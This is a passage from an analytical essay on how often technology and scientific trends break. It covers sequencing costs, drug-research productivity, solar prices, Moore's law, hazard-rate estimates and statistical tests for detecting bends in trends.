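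The fall looks more sudden on the chart than it was. NHGRI's figures cover only Sanger sequencing up to October 2007 and the new methods from January 2008, although the first new machines went on sale in 2005. The product also changed. The new machines read short pieces, which are easiest to put in order by matching them to an existing human genome that scientists had built with the older method. But these details can explain only a small part of a 900-fold fall.

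Extending the 2001–2007 trend gives a cost of $1.3 million per genome in October 2011, about 170 times the actual cost. For May 2022 it gives about $14,000, which is only 27 times the actual cost. The error shrank because the new methods produced one very large drop, and after 2011 costs fell more slowly than they had before 2008. Extending the trend from the four fast years would have been far less accurate, giving a cost of about a hundredth of a cent per genome in May 2022.

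Sequencing costs also fell unevenly after 2011. They changed little for three years, then dropped by two-thirds between April and July 2015. Weak competition may partly explain the slower pace, since Illumina dominated the market for most of the decade.

Prices have probably kept falling since the series ended. Front Line Genomics reports that Illumina claimed in 2024 that it could sequence a genome for as little as $200, and in 2025 its rival Ultima Genomics advertised $80. These figures are not directly comparable with the older series, because they are sellers' prices, mostly for materials, while the series also counts costs such as labour and equipment. NHGRI warns that estimates of the cost of a genome are hard to compare for reasons like this.

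### Drug research: the trend that ran backwards

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a hundredfold fall over sixty years. The number of approvals had hardly changed, while spending had risen sharply. Research tools had improved greatly over the same period. McCarthy-Page (2024), in *Dr Jack Scannell on Pharma's Evolving Landscape*, notes that X-ray crystallography, which reveals the shapes of molecules, had become ten thousand times cheaper.

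Scannell and his colleagues proposed four main causes. New drugs have to compete with old ones that still work and have become cheap. Regulators tighten the rules after each safety scandal and seldom loosen them. Companies that had earned high returns added people and projects too freely. The industry also overestimated how much basic biology and the mass testing of chemicals would improve the odds of success in patients.

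The first cause has strong support. In a later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell reports that unbranded copies of older drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 per cent now. This pushes research towards diseases where it has had least success, such as Alzheimer's.

He now also puts more weight on the quality of the laboratory and animal tests that companies use to choose drugs. A test that better predicts which candidates will work in patients is usually worth more than the ability to screen ten or even a hundred times as many. The best tests, such as those for antibiotics, led to good drugs, which became cheap and made further research in the field unprofitable, so companies were left with the diseases for which their tests are poor. If this is right, cheaper tools mostly speed up the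 selection of candidates that later fail in patients.

Part of the decline may reflect how spending is adjusted for inflation. *Is the Pharmaceutical Industry in a Productivity Crisis?* objects that many figures ignore how fast the price of research itself has risen. Scannell's figures adjust for general inflation, which isn't quite the right correction. If research costs rose 2 percentage points a year faster than other prices, the difference would account for a factor of about three over sixty years, which would still leave a fall of about thirtyfold.

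### Did the decline stop in 2010?

The evidence for a turn comes from *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and two others. Three of the four worked for the Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies and paid for the research. According to a summary by Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) in *Journal Club*, the cost of a new drug stabilized over the following decade. Approvals varied between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010 and have since roughly doubled. Charles River Laboratories reports 46 for 2025.

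Genetics is a likely cause of the recovery. When one faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can find the right patients and build a realistic laboratory test. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* estimates that drugs with genetic support are two to three times as likely to succeed as those without it. Cheap sequencing may therefore have helped, though mainly for rare diseases and some cancers. Approval can also be quicker or easier for rare diseases. But each new drug now suits fewer patients, so counting drugs overstates the recovery.

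A previous recovery didn't last. Pink Sheet's *Has R&D Productivity Rebounded?* pointed out in late 2018 that the 120 drug approvals since 2016 were no more than the 122 in 1996–98, and that approvals had dropped to 20 in 2005 after that earlier peak.

More recent accounts disagree. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a 2026 essay by an investor, reports that Scannell has since found that the decline is continuing. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest companies, finds "recent stabilization" but no sustained turnaround, because too many drugs still fail in late trials.

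By a rough calculation, the number of new drugs approved in America per real dollar of research spending fell by about 10 per cent between 2016–18 and 2023–25, whereas the old trend implies a fall of 42 per cent. Approvals rose by 19 per cent, from 127 to 151. Citeline reports that industry research spending grew by 7.7 per cent a year from 2016 to 2024. After general inflation, that is about 31 per cent over the seven years between the midpoints of the two periods.

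Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* shows a similar pattern for large companies. The cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, an increase of about 50 per cent after inflation. Under the old trend, it would have more than tripled. Costs therefore seem to have kept rising, but at well under half the former rate.

Profits are a poor guide here. Deloitte's estimate of the return on research fell from 10.1 per cent in 2010 to 1.2 per cent in 2022, then recovered to 7.0 per cent in 2025. Without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9 per cent.

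### What forecasters could have seen five years earlier

| Trend | Before the break | After the break | Distance from the old line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk density | Up 40% a year | Up 5% a year to 2021, then about 16% | 23 times lower by 2021 | Changed slope |
| Cost of a genome | Down 35% a year | Down 82% a year to 2011, then 22% | 170 times lower by 2011, 27 times by 2022 | Changed slope twice |
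| New drugs per real research dollar | Down 7% a year | Down about 1 to 3% a year | Cost per drug about half as high by 2025 | Probably changed slope |

A forecaster in 2005 could have dated the slowdown in disk density to within a couple of years, because engineers had understood the heat problem for years. In 2000 Roger Wood had argued that about 1,000 gigabits per square inch was feasible, and at 40 per cent growth a year, the 110 gigabits of 2005 would have reached that level around the start of 2012. But an earlier estimate based on the same physics had been far too low. In 1997 Charap, Lu and He put the limit at about 36 gigabits, and by 2005 Seagate was shipping disks with about three times that density. The forecaster would also have had to guess when heat-assisted recording would be ready, which the industry itself got badly wrong.

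Hardly anyone could have predicted the turn in drug discovery. Approvals were near their low point in 2005, and the news was still bad when the trend turned. Science|Business' *Number of new drugs hits ten-year low in 2010* (2011) reported that the number of drugs entering each stage of human trials had fallen by about half, and offered no prospect of a quick recovery. Scannell and his colleagues suggested in 2012 that their law might not hold in the years ahead, but by then the new trend had probably begun.

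Nothing in the sequencing data of 2003 pointed to the faster fall in cost that followed, but several companies were already working on ways to read many fragments at once. In 2004 NHGRI began funding such work, aiming for a $100,000 genome in about five years and a $1,000 genome in about ten. A genome cost $108,000 in July 2009 and $1,245 in October 2015. Extending the 2001–2004 trend would have given about $1.5 million for 2009, so NHGRI's target was a much better forecast. But a target and a promising method aren't enough by themselves, since the disk industry had both in 2014 and reached only a fifth of its planned density.

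## Calculating how often trends break

The trends in disk storage, gene sequencing and drug research are well known partly because they broke, so they are a poor guide to how often trends break. To estimate that, we need a large collection of trends, ideally one that nobody selected based on how the trends ended. The closest we have is a database of technology costs. Several groups have used it for hindcasts, in which they forecast the later years of each record using only the early years, then scored the forecasts against what happened.

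### Fifty-three technology costs

Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 products, from transistors and solar modules to polyester, beer and milk. They start from each product's latest cost and extend its average yearly change over the last m years. Under their random walk with drift, the expected squared error τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the typical yearly shock to the logarithm of the cost. The second term arises because the average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and forecasting τ years ahead multiplies any error in that average by τ.

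If K is 0.1 and a forecast ten years ahead is based on ten yearly changes, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2. The standard error is therefore about 0.45 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 1.6. A K of 0.1 is typical of a technology whose cost falls by 10 per cent a year. The central forecast for such a technology is that its cost in ten years will be 37 per cent of today's, with about a two in three chance that the true figure will be between 24 and 57 per cent.

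Real errors were larger than this. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from just six years of data, and the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. They could match the larger errors by assuming that 63 per cent of each year's shock recurs the next year. With this correction, the typical miss in the example rises from a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. They chose 63 per cent to fit the forecast errors, but when they estimated the share directly from the cost records, it averaged only about 25 per cent. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

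To pool the errors, they divided each one by the size the corrected formula predicts for that technology and horizon. If the model is right, the scaled errors from a two-year forecast for beer and a fifteen-year forecast for transistors should come from the same distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails. The scaled errors fit that distribution, with differences no larger than chance would produce. A forecaster can therefore use the formula to put error bars on forecasts for a technology with a short record.

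Farmer and Lafond saw several clear structural breaks in their data but did not model them. Their measured forecast errors still include the effect of these breaks, and they conclude that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Their forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tried in their main test. This supports their conclusion, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if slopes changed often. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, though, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, and few of the records are long enough to show by how much.

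The error bars are so wide that some famous breaks are hard to detect from the data alone. Farmer and Lafond's record of disk costs has 19 yearly changes and a K of 0.32. By 2014, disk prices were about seven times what the trend before 2010 implied, a miss of 1.95 in natural logarithms. The corrected formula gives a standard error of 0.91 for a four-year forecast, so the miss was 2.1 standard errors, only just outside the 95 per cent range. Engineers knew the physical cause of the slowdown, but someone with only the prices could barely have distinguished it from chance.

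### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of solar module prices that we can now check. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, with a K of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling at that rate, with about a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives a 2019 price of $0.38 per watt. *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) gives September 2026 prices of $0.11 in China, $0.14 to $0.25 in India and $0.30 in the United States. The table shows all of these prices in 2013 dollars, alongside forecasts calculated from the published parameters.

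| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | $0.45 | $0.22 |
| 95 per cent range | $0.16 to $1.27 | $0.04 to $1.21 |
| Actual price | $0.34 | China $0.08, India $0.10 to $0.18, United States $0.21 |

Every price is inside the range, but the 2026 range is so wide that missing it would have been difficult. The central forecast was right for the United States, where import tariffs keep prices up. But the 2013 figure was an average selling price, and most modules now come from China, so the Chinese price is probably the fairer comparison. That price is nearly a third of the forecast and implies a fall of about 16 per cent a year.

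Some of that fall may not last, because a price war can temporarily push prices below the trend in costs. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that Chinese manufacturers competed by cutting prices between 2022 and 2025, after which prices held roughly steady into early 2026 and the industry association announced plans to reduce production.

Observers disagree about whether the long decline in solar costs is ending. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, report that the costs of solar power have begun to stabilise, and expect slower falls until 2035. Jäger-Waldau (2026) thinks the cost of whole solar systems is still trending downward, despite fluctuations in module prices. Under the random-walk model, one flat year would be weak evidence that the trend has broken. If the trend implied a 10 per cent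 fall, the miss would be about 0.1, which is smaller than a typical yearly shock.

Experts have not obviously done better than these simple extrapolations. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison in which both experts and models underestimated how fast the costs of six energy technologies would fall. But Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

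### Production, time and damping

Knowing how much of a product people will make should in principle allow better cost forecasts than knowing only the date. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production, forecast best, narrowly ahead of a plain exponential trend over time. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison. Its extra parameter mostly fitted noise when records were short.

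Lafond and colleagues found that the same two methods performed almost equally well, but their test overstates the accuracy of Wright's law because they supplied it with the true future production. In a real forecast, someone would have to predict production as well.

Nagy and colleagues also used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of solar electricity for homes. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Interpolating between these gives about 3.5 cents for 2025, or 2.3 cents for large plants by their rule that these cost two-thirds as much. Electricity from large plants actually cost 4.4 cents in 2025, or roughly 3 after adjusting for inflation. So solar electricity became cheaper somewhat more slowly than forecast, even though modules became cheaper faster than forecast, because the costs of land, installation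 and finance don't follow the price of modules.

Experience curves can break too. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law almost perfectly since the start of the space age. But a statistical test in the paper suggests that the curve has been steeper since about 2010. If the steeper slope continues and payloads grow by 13.3 per cent a year, the cost would fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This record could reasonably be classified as "held" or "changed slope".

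Forecasting competitions offer a different lesson. In these contests, statisticians apply many methods to the same set of records and compare the results. The M3 competition, published in 2000, used 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics. A method that gradually flattens the trend did better on average than one that extends it in a straight line. Gardner and McKenzie had proposed this damped trend in 1985. Each future step is a fixed fraction φ of the one before, so a forecast h steps ahead includes only

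φ + φ² + … + φʰ

steps' worth of the current trend. With φ = 0.9, a ten-year forecast contains 5.9 years of trend, and even an infinitely long one contains only nine.

Damping would have reduced the forecast error for disks. Extending 40 per cent growth from 2010 to 2021 overestimates density by a factor of 23, while damping the same trend with φ = 0.9 overestimates it by a factor of less than five. But damping would have made the forecast for solar modules worse. The damped price forecast for 2026 is about $0.42 in 2013 dollars, twice the American price and five times the Chinese one.

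The competitions also mostly damped trends in the raw numbers. Damping might matter even more for a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is a much bolder forecast than a straight line in dollars or tonnes. The technology hindcasts support this only weakly, since Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. A sensible compromise is to extend a well-established cost trend undamped for about a decade and flatten it somewhat after that.

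### Searching for sudden jumps

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for a narrower kind of event, in which a technology leaps far ahead of its trend in one step. It measures a jump by the number of years of ordinary progress skipped. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

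| Type of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 (53%) |
| At least 100 years | 15 (39%) |
| At least 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 (32%) |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that just ten events produced all the jumps that were both large and clear. The first nuclear weapons, for instance, put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. Particle accelerators and chess programs had no jump of ten years or more.

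AI Impacts treats these shares as an upper bound because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would make 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure. AI Impacts also found about 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, or about a 1 per cent chance per decade for each trend.

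This rate is far too low to be an estimate of how often trends break. It leaves out every slowdown, and measuring jumps in years of progress at the old rate makes them almost impossible in fast trends. If a cost falls by 1 per cent a year, a 100-year jump is a 2.7-fold fall. If it falls by 35 per cent a year, as the cost of sequencing did before 2007, a 100-year jump is a fall of more than a billion-billion-fold. One of the biggest breaks on record, when new sequencing methods put costs 170 times below their old trend over four years, was a jump of only about 12 years.

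A jump also doesn't always change the slope that follows. It did when a new superconductor appeared in 1987, and the record temperature for superconductivity went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7. But a bridge that is far longer than any before it may just hold the record until others catch up, and forecasts that ignored it would soon be accurate again.

### From a count to a hazard rate

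The laws and trends discussed so far can be sorted by the five verdicts. The count excludes the earthquake law because the corrected test had too few independent observations to settle whether the law holds.

| Verdict | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Held over the tested range | 2 | Gravity, solar module prices |
| Never fitted well | 3 | Zipf's exact law for cities, scale-free networks, Kleiber's law for mammals |
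| Ended at a limit of range | 2 | Hall-Petch, clock speed |
| Changed slope | 8 | Word frequencies, Kleiber's law for all life, transistors per product, transistors per area, cost per transistor, disk density, cost of a genome, new drugs per research dollar |
| Survived only by redefinition | 0 | Transistors per product partly belongs here |

Ten of the 12 trends that ever fitted broke. This 83 per cent rate isn't tied to a fixed period, so it can't be used as the chance that a new trend will break. Almost any technology trend will break if people watch it for long enough. The law of gravity has passed tests across 17 orders of magnitude, while the first trend in sequencing costs lasted six years.

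A hazard rate solves this by dividing the number of breaks by the exposure, which is the total time or range over which a break could have happened. The next table gives this rate for the trends over time. It includes only one of the three measures of transistor numbers, since they would largely count the same events, and it counts each trend only up to its first break.

| Trend | Years | Total change | Orders of magnitude | Broke? |
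|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, 1979–2004 | 25 | 760-fold | 2.9 | Yes |
| Components per chip, 1959–1975 | 16 | 65,000-fold | 4.8 | Yes |
| Disk density, 1990–2010 | 20 | 6,350-fold | 3.8 | Yes |
| Cost of a genome, 2001–2007 | 6 | 13-fold | 1.1 | Yes |
| New drugs per research dollar, 1950–2010 | 60 | 100-fold | 2.0 | Yes |
| Solar module price, 1976–2026 | 50 | 1,200-fold | 3.1 | Not yet |
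| Total | 177 | | 17.7 | 5 breaks |

Five breaks in 177 years is a hazard rate of 0.028 per year, or 0.28 per decade. If the hazard h stays constant, the chance of surviving an exposure of t is

S = e^(−h·t).

For one decade that is e^(−0.28), or about 75 per cent, and for two decades 57 per cent.

The same five breaks occurred over 17.7 orders of magnitude, a hazard of 0.28 per order of magnitude. This equals the hazard per decade only because these trends happened to average one order of magnitude per decade. For faster or slower trends, the choice of unit makes a large difference.

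| Growth per year | Change in ten years | Chance of surviving ten years, by decades | Chance of surviving ten years, by orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2-fold | 75% | 92% |
| 26% | 10-fold | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 1,000-fold | 75% | 43% |

There is some reason to measure how far a trend runs before breaking in orders of magnitude rather than years. Physical limits depend on quantities such as the size of a grain or the voltage of a transistor, not on the date. In the table, the time before a break varies tenfold, from 6 to 60 years, while the change before a break varies only about fourfold, from 1.1 to 4.8 orders of magnitude. But five breaks are very few, and the drug research trend broke for reasons that had little to do with how far it had run. Calculating the rate both ways is safer, with a large gap between the results treated as part of the uncertainty.

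Even with the unit fixed, five breaks are too few to give a precise estimate. The 95 per cent interval for the chance of a break per decade runs from about 9 to 48 per cent. The estimate also depends on whether the years after a break are counted. After its break in 1975, the number of transistors per product kept doubling every two years for roughly 49 years. Counting those years as exposure raises the chance that a trend survives ten years from 75 to 80 per cent.

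For power laws that don't involve time, the natural measure of exposure is the range of the input. Hall-Petch held for about 5 orders of magnitude of grain size, and Zipf's law for words held for 4 or 5 orders of magnitude of rank. Kleiber's line held for 11 orders of magnitude of body mass, if we generously count all animals. Together with the 17 for gravity, that makes three breaks in about 37 orders of magnitude, or a 92 per cent chance that a law will hold over the next order of magnitude. Without gravity the chance is 86 per cent, so including gravity nearly halves the estimated risk. We can't pool these figures with those for the technology trends, where the orders of magnitude measure how far the output has moved.

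### Judging a trend by its age

Someone who knows nothing about a trend except its age can still make an estimate. Suppose they come across it at a random moment in its life. They are then as likely to be in the first half of that life as in the second, and in the first half, more of it lies ahead than behind. So a trend of age n has an even chance of lasting at least another n. The astrophysicist Richard Gott made this argument well known in 1993. More generally, the chance of lasting another t years is

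n / (n + t).

A 50-year-old trend therefore has an 83 per cent chance of surviving ten more years, and a 5-year-old trend has a 33 per cent chance. The constant hazard calculated above gives 75 per cent for both. The two methods agree for a 30-year-old trend.

The age rule implies a hazard that falls as a trend gets older, which may seem odd for something that is approaching a limit. But the same formula follows if each trend has a constant but unknown hazard, and all values seem equally likely beforehand. In that case, the estimated hazard falls with age because longer survival is evidence that the trend was one of the safer ones from the start.

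The rule's weak point is its assumption that we discover a trend at a random moment in its life. We seldom do, because people tend to name a trend after it has run for a long time. Kryder's law got its name in 2005, when the trend was at least 15 years old, and the trend broke five years later. Eroom's law got its name in 2012, about two years after the decline it describes had probably slowed. Moore was an exception, since he had only six years of data in 1965. His ten-year forecast came true, though the rule would have given it a 38 per cent chance.

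The rule also ignores everything the forecaster knows besides the trend's age. A storage engineer in 2005 who understood how heat reverses the magnetization of small grains had much better information than the age of the trend.

### What the samples leave out

All these estimates depend on how the trends got into the sample. Some trends are famous because they lasted. Nobody names a trend that stops after three years, so short-lived trends are missing and the estimated hazard is too low. Counting the years before a surviving trend was named lowers the estimate further. Kryder's law, for example, was named in 2005. If disk density had stalled in 1995, the law would never have been named and would not be in the sample, so strictly only the five years after the naming count as exposure.

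Other trends, such as those in disks, sequencing and drug research, are standard examples in discussions of Moore's law because they broke. A sample built from such examples makes the hazard look too high. The two biases don't reliably cancel.

The technology databases avoid most of the fame problem but have other gaps. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement. Some of these, such as crude oil, may never have had a trend to break. But Farmer and Lafond judged improvement over each technology's full record, including the later years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A technology whose costs fell for a decade and then rose could have failed that test, even though a forecaster at the end of that decade would have had good reason to extend the trend. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13.

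The samples also leave out technologies that failed early. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, which products usually stop generating when they lose their market. They report that production seldom fell much in their sample. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published experience curves, and warn of a strong sample bias because people tend to publish curves that look good. They think the same bias almost certainly gave rise to the traditional rule that costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of production.

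Much of the best evidence that cost trends seldom break comes from records that stop just before an event that probably broke many of them. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of their cost series end around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. The 1973 oil crisis then sharply raised the cost of the raw materials for plastics and other petrochemicals.

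A more reliable base rate would need a list of trends made before anyone knew how they ended. For example, one could take every straight line on a logarithmic chart in engineering journals from 1990 and follow each one to the present, including those for products that no longer exist.

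## Warning signs that came before breaks, and false alarms

A base rate ignores what people know about how a particular trend works. Engineers and investors who worry that a trend will break usually look for something more specific, such as:

- a physical limit that the trend will reach within a few doublings
- a bend in the latest data
- rising cost or effort for each step
- a quiet change in the quantity on the chart
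- dependence on a new source of progress because an old one has run out

A good warning sign appears before most breaks and seldom at other times. The second requirement is harder to check because people tend to remember the warnings that came true. Moore's law is a useful test case for false alarms, since experts kept seeing signs of its end for decades while it continued.

### When a source of progress runs out

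Moore's 1975 warning had the best timing of any in these histories, although he second-guessed it. Designers had almost no wasted space left to remove from a chip, so his calculation implied that the yearly doubling would slow at once, but he forecast five more years at the old pace. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) explains that he knew too much about what Intel had in its laboratory. A new type of memory chip was almost ready and a larger one was on the way, and together they would have kept the number of components per chip doubling every year.

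Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from a chip's packaging could erase stored data. The new memories were especially sensitive to this, and Intel never sold them. The slope changed immediately, as the calculation had implied. The new doubling time was closer to the 1.7 years or so implied by the remaining sources of progress than to the two years Moore had announced.

Moore's method of adding up the remaining sources of improvement also applies to clock speed, which lost one of its main sources when voltage stopped falling. But chip makers have often replaced an exhausted source in time. Scientific American's *Moore's Law* quotes an Intel vice president who said, around 2012, that the industry had been modifying its technology every five or seven years for 40 years.

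A new source can also speed up a trend, as it did in gene sequencing. In *Keynote Transcript*, a speech to chip designers, Moore (2003) said he had expected the shrinking of chip features to slow down, but it had sped up. A forecast that depends on a new source is therefore less certain in both directions.

### Premature obituaries of Moore's law

Predictions that chips were about to stop improving are older than Moore's law. In *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices*, Wallmark and Marcus (1961) concluded that "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached". They put the maximum density at about 10 billion components per cubic inch, which gives each component a cube about 12 micrometres wide. Each transistor on Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip has a square about 0.12 micrometres wide.

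Hoeneisen and Mead were more careful in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics* (1972). They calculated a limit of 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre, which chips would reach within a decade if the number of transistors kept doubling every year. Nvidia's A100 chip has about 6.5 billion per square centimetre. Hoeneisen and Mead stressed that their calculation applied only to flat transistors with silicon dioxide as the insulator. They thought the insulator had to be at least 5 nanometres thick to keep electrons from tunnelling through it, but by 2003 chip makers were using layers of about 2 nanometres.

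Their lower limit of 0.7 volts for the supply voltage of the smallest transistors has held up much better. It is close to the nominal voltage of recent manufacturing processes, though this is partly luck, because they derived it from the 5-nanometre insulator.

Moore made similar mistakes. He once thought that chip features could not get much smaller than 1 micrometre, about two wavelengths of visible light. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, a news report on his 2003 speech, says the industry passed that point in 1986. After chip makers switched to ultraviolet light, Moore thought 0.25 micrometres might be the limit. In 1995 he doubted that conventional optics could print features smaller than 0.18 micrometres. *Limits of computing*, a magazine article from the late 1990s, gave about 0.1 micrometres as the limit for ultraviolet lasers. By 2003 engineers were printing lines a quarter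 as wide as the wavelength of their light.

Extending the line worked better. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) noted that the smallest chip features had been shrinking by about 13 per cent a year since 1958 and at that rate would reach 0.1 micrometres around 2000. Chips with 0.09-micrometre features were in production by early 2003, so the extrapolation was about two years early.

Most of these forecasters had found the limit of a method and treated it as the limit of the trend. Engineers can print finer lines by changing the light source, the lens or the light-sensitive coating, but they can't change how a transistor's leakage depends on temperature, so that limit held. In the 2003 speech, Moore called the growth in leakage a steep exponential and suspected that voltage could not fall much below 1 volt, though he added that he had been wrong about many other limits. Clock speed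 stopped rising in 2004.

Even when a limit is real, a poor estimate of its size gives a poor prediction of when a trend will reach it. The error in years is the number of doublings by which the estimate is wrong, multiplied by the doubling time. The 1997 estimate of the limit for disks, 36 gigabits per square inch, was too low by a factor of about 28 compared with the later estimate of 1,000. At 40 per cent growth a year, that difference moves the predicted date by ten years.

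Some of the more recent predictions that Moore's law would end were more accurate than their reputation suggests. Merritt (2013), in *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says*, reports a prediction by Robert Colwell, a former Intel engineer then at the American military's research agency, that the law would end between 2020 and 2022, at the 7- or 5-nanometre generation. Colwell was talking about a doubling every two years, and that pace does seem to have ended. Intel's chief executive already put the doubling time at about two and a half years in 2015, as Borwein and Bailey (2015) report, so Colwell's date was, if anything, slightly late. A later chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, put it at about three years in 2023. Fortune (2024) still counts predictions of an end in 2020 among the failures, because chips have kept shrinking.

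Optimists' records need the same care. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's law was greatly exaggerated*, the analyst G. D. Hutcheson puts his own score on Moore's law at 38 to 0. Someone who predicts every year that a trend will continue will be right every year until it breaks, so a perfect score is weak evidence of skill. Optimistic forecasts about chips have failed too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* points out that the predicted 10-terahertz chips never arrived.

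### Rising effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of various industries, products and companies with the number of researchers behind it. They found that research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, was falling sharply nearly everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

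The increase works out to about 7 per cent more researchers each year, or 14 per cent more for each doubling. This warning sign was present for four decades while the trend held. The industry could afford the extra researchers because its sales were growing by about 14 per cent a year, according to Moore's 2003 speech. At that rate, a company could employ 7 per cent more researchers and raise their pay by 6 per cent every year without spending a larger share of its sales on them.

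Rising factory costs caused false alarms for the same reason. Moore noted in 1995 that a typical production tool had cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, and he expected money to determine the pace of progress. Hutcheson recalls that many people cited billion-dollar factories as evidence that Moore's law would soon end. Factories now cost about ten times as much, and he still sees no economic barrier.

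Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study by Bloom and colleagues, goes further and questions whether rising effort is a sign of anything. Chips had become about 32 million times denser, and the next doubling meant adding as much density as all the previous ones combined, so it is hardly surprising that it took more people. On this view, constant exponential growth is the odd assumption, and we should expect it to take more and more effort.

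Rising effort does show what would happen if funding stopped growing. If the number of researchers stayed fixed and each doubling still needed 14 per cent more work than the last, each would take 14 per cent longer. After five doublings the pace would have halved, from one every two years to one every four. On a chart, the line would bend gradually rather than flatten suddenly. To date the bend, a forecaster has to know when funding will stop growing, which a record of rising effort doesn't show.

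### How soon can a test detect a bend?

The simplest way to look for a bend is to calculate the local exponent, which is the slope of a power law over a short stretch of the data. If doubling the input first multiplies the output by 1.68 and the next doubling multiplies it by 1.59, the local exponent has fallen from 0.75 to 0.67. The equivalent for a trend over time is the percentage change from one year to the next. Both measures are noisy, because a single bad measurement can change the slope on either side of it.

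A change-point test asks whether a change in slope is larger than the noise would produce.

1. Fit one line to the whole record and add up the squared misses.
2. Split the record at the suspected date, fit a separate line to each part, and add up the squared misses again.
3. Check whether the total has fallen by more than chance would explain. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so some improvement means nothing.

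Suppose the cost of some product falls by an average of 10 per cent a year for 20 years, and the yearly changes typically differ from that average by 10 percentage points. Then the cost stops falling. If the shocks accumulate, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, the test should compare the average yearly change before and after the bend. After n flat years, the difference between the averages divided by its standard error is

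z = 10 / (10·√(1/20 + 1/n)).

A test statistic above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if the date of the bend was chosen in advance, but the threshold in standard tables rises to about 2.95 if the analyst searched the record for the most convincing date.

| Years since the bend | Typical value of z | Significant if the date was named in advance? | Significant if the analyst searched for the date? |
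|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | No | No |
| 3 | 1.62 | No | No |
| 5 | 2.00 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 2.58 | Yes | No |
| 16 | 2.98 | Yes | Yes |

Even when a trend has stopped completely, detecting this typically takes 5 years if the date of the change is known and 16 if it isn't, or longer with bad luck. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the fall had only slowed from 10 to 5 per cent a year, the test would need 67 years with a known date. Without one, it would probably never detect the change, because 20 years is too short a record of the old slope.

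The threshold has to be higher when an analyst picks the date by searching the record, because every record has some date where the data before and after differ most, even if only by chance. In a long record with no bend, the largest value of z passes 1.96 about a third of the time, so someone who picks the date by eye and then applies the ordinary test will often find a bend that isn't there. Disputes over when AI progress sped up involve the same problem.

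Hansen (2012), in *Advanced Time Series and Forecasting*, tested for a break in a model of American economic growth from 1960 to 2011. The best break date gave a p-value of 0.008, even with the stricter thresholds. But those thresholds assume a long record. When Hansen simulated records of the actual length without a break, 10.6 per cent of them produced a result at least as strong. The best estimate of the break date was late 1980, but one method gave a 90 per cent interval from 1979 to 1982 and a more cautious one gave 1981 to 2011.

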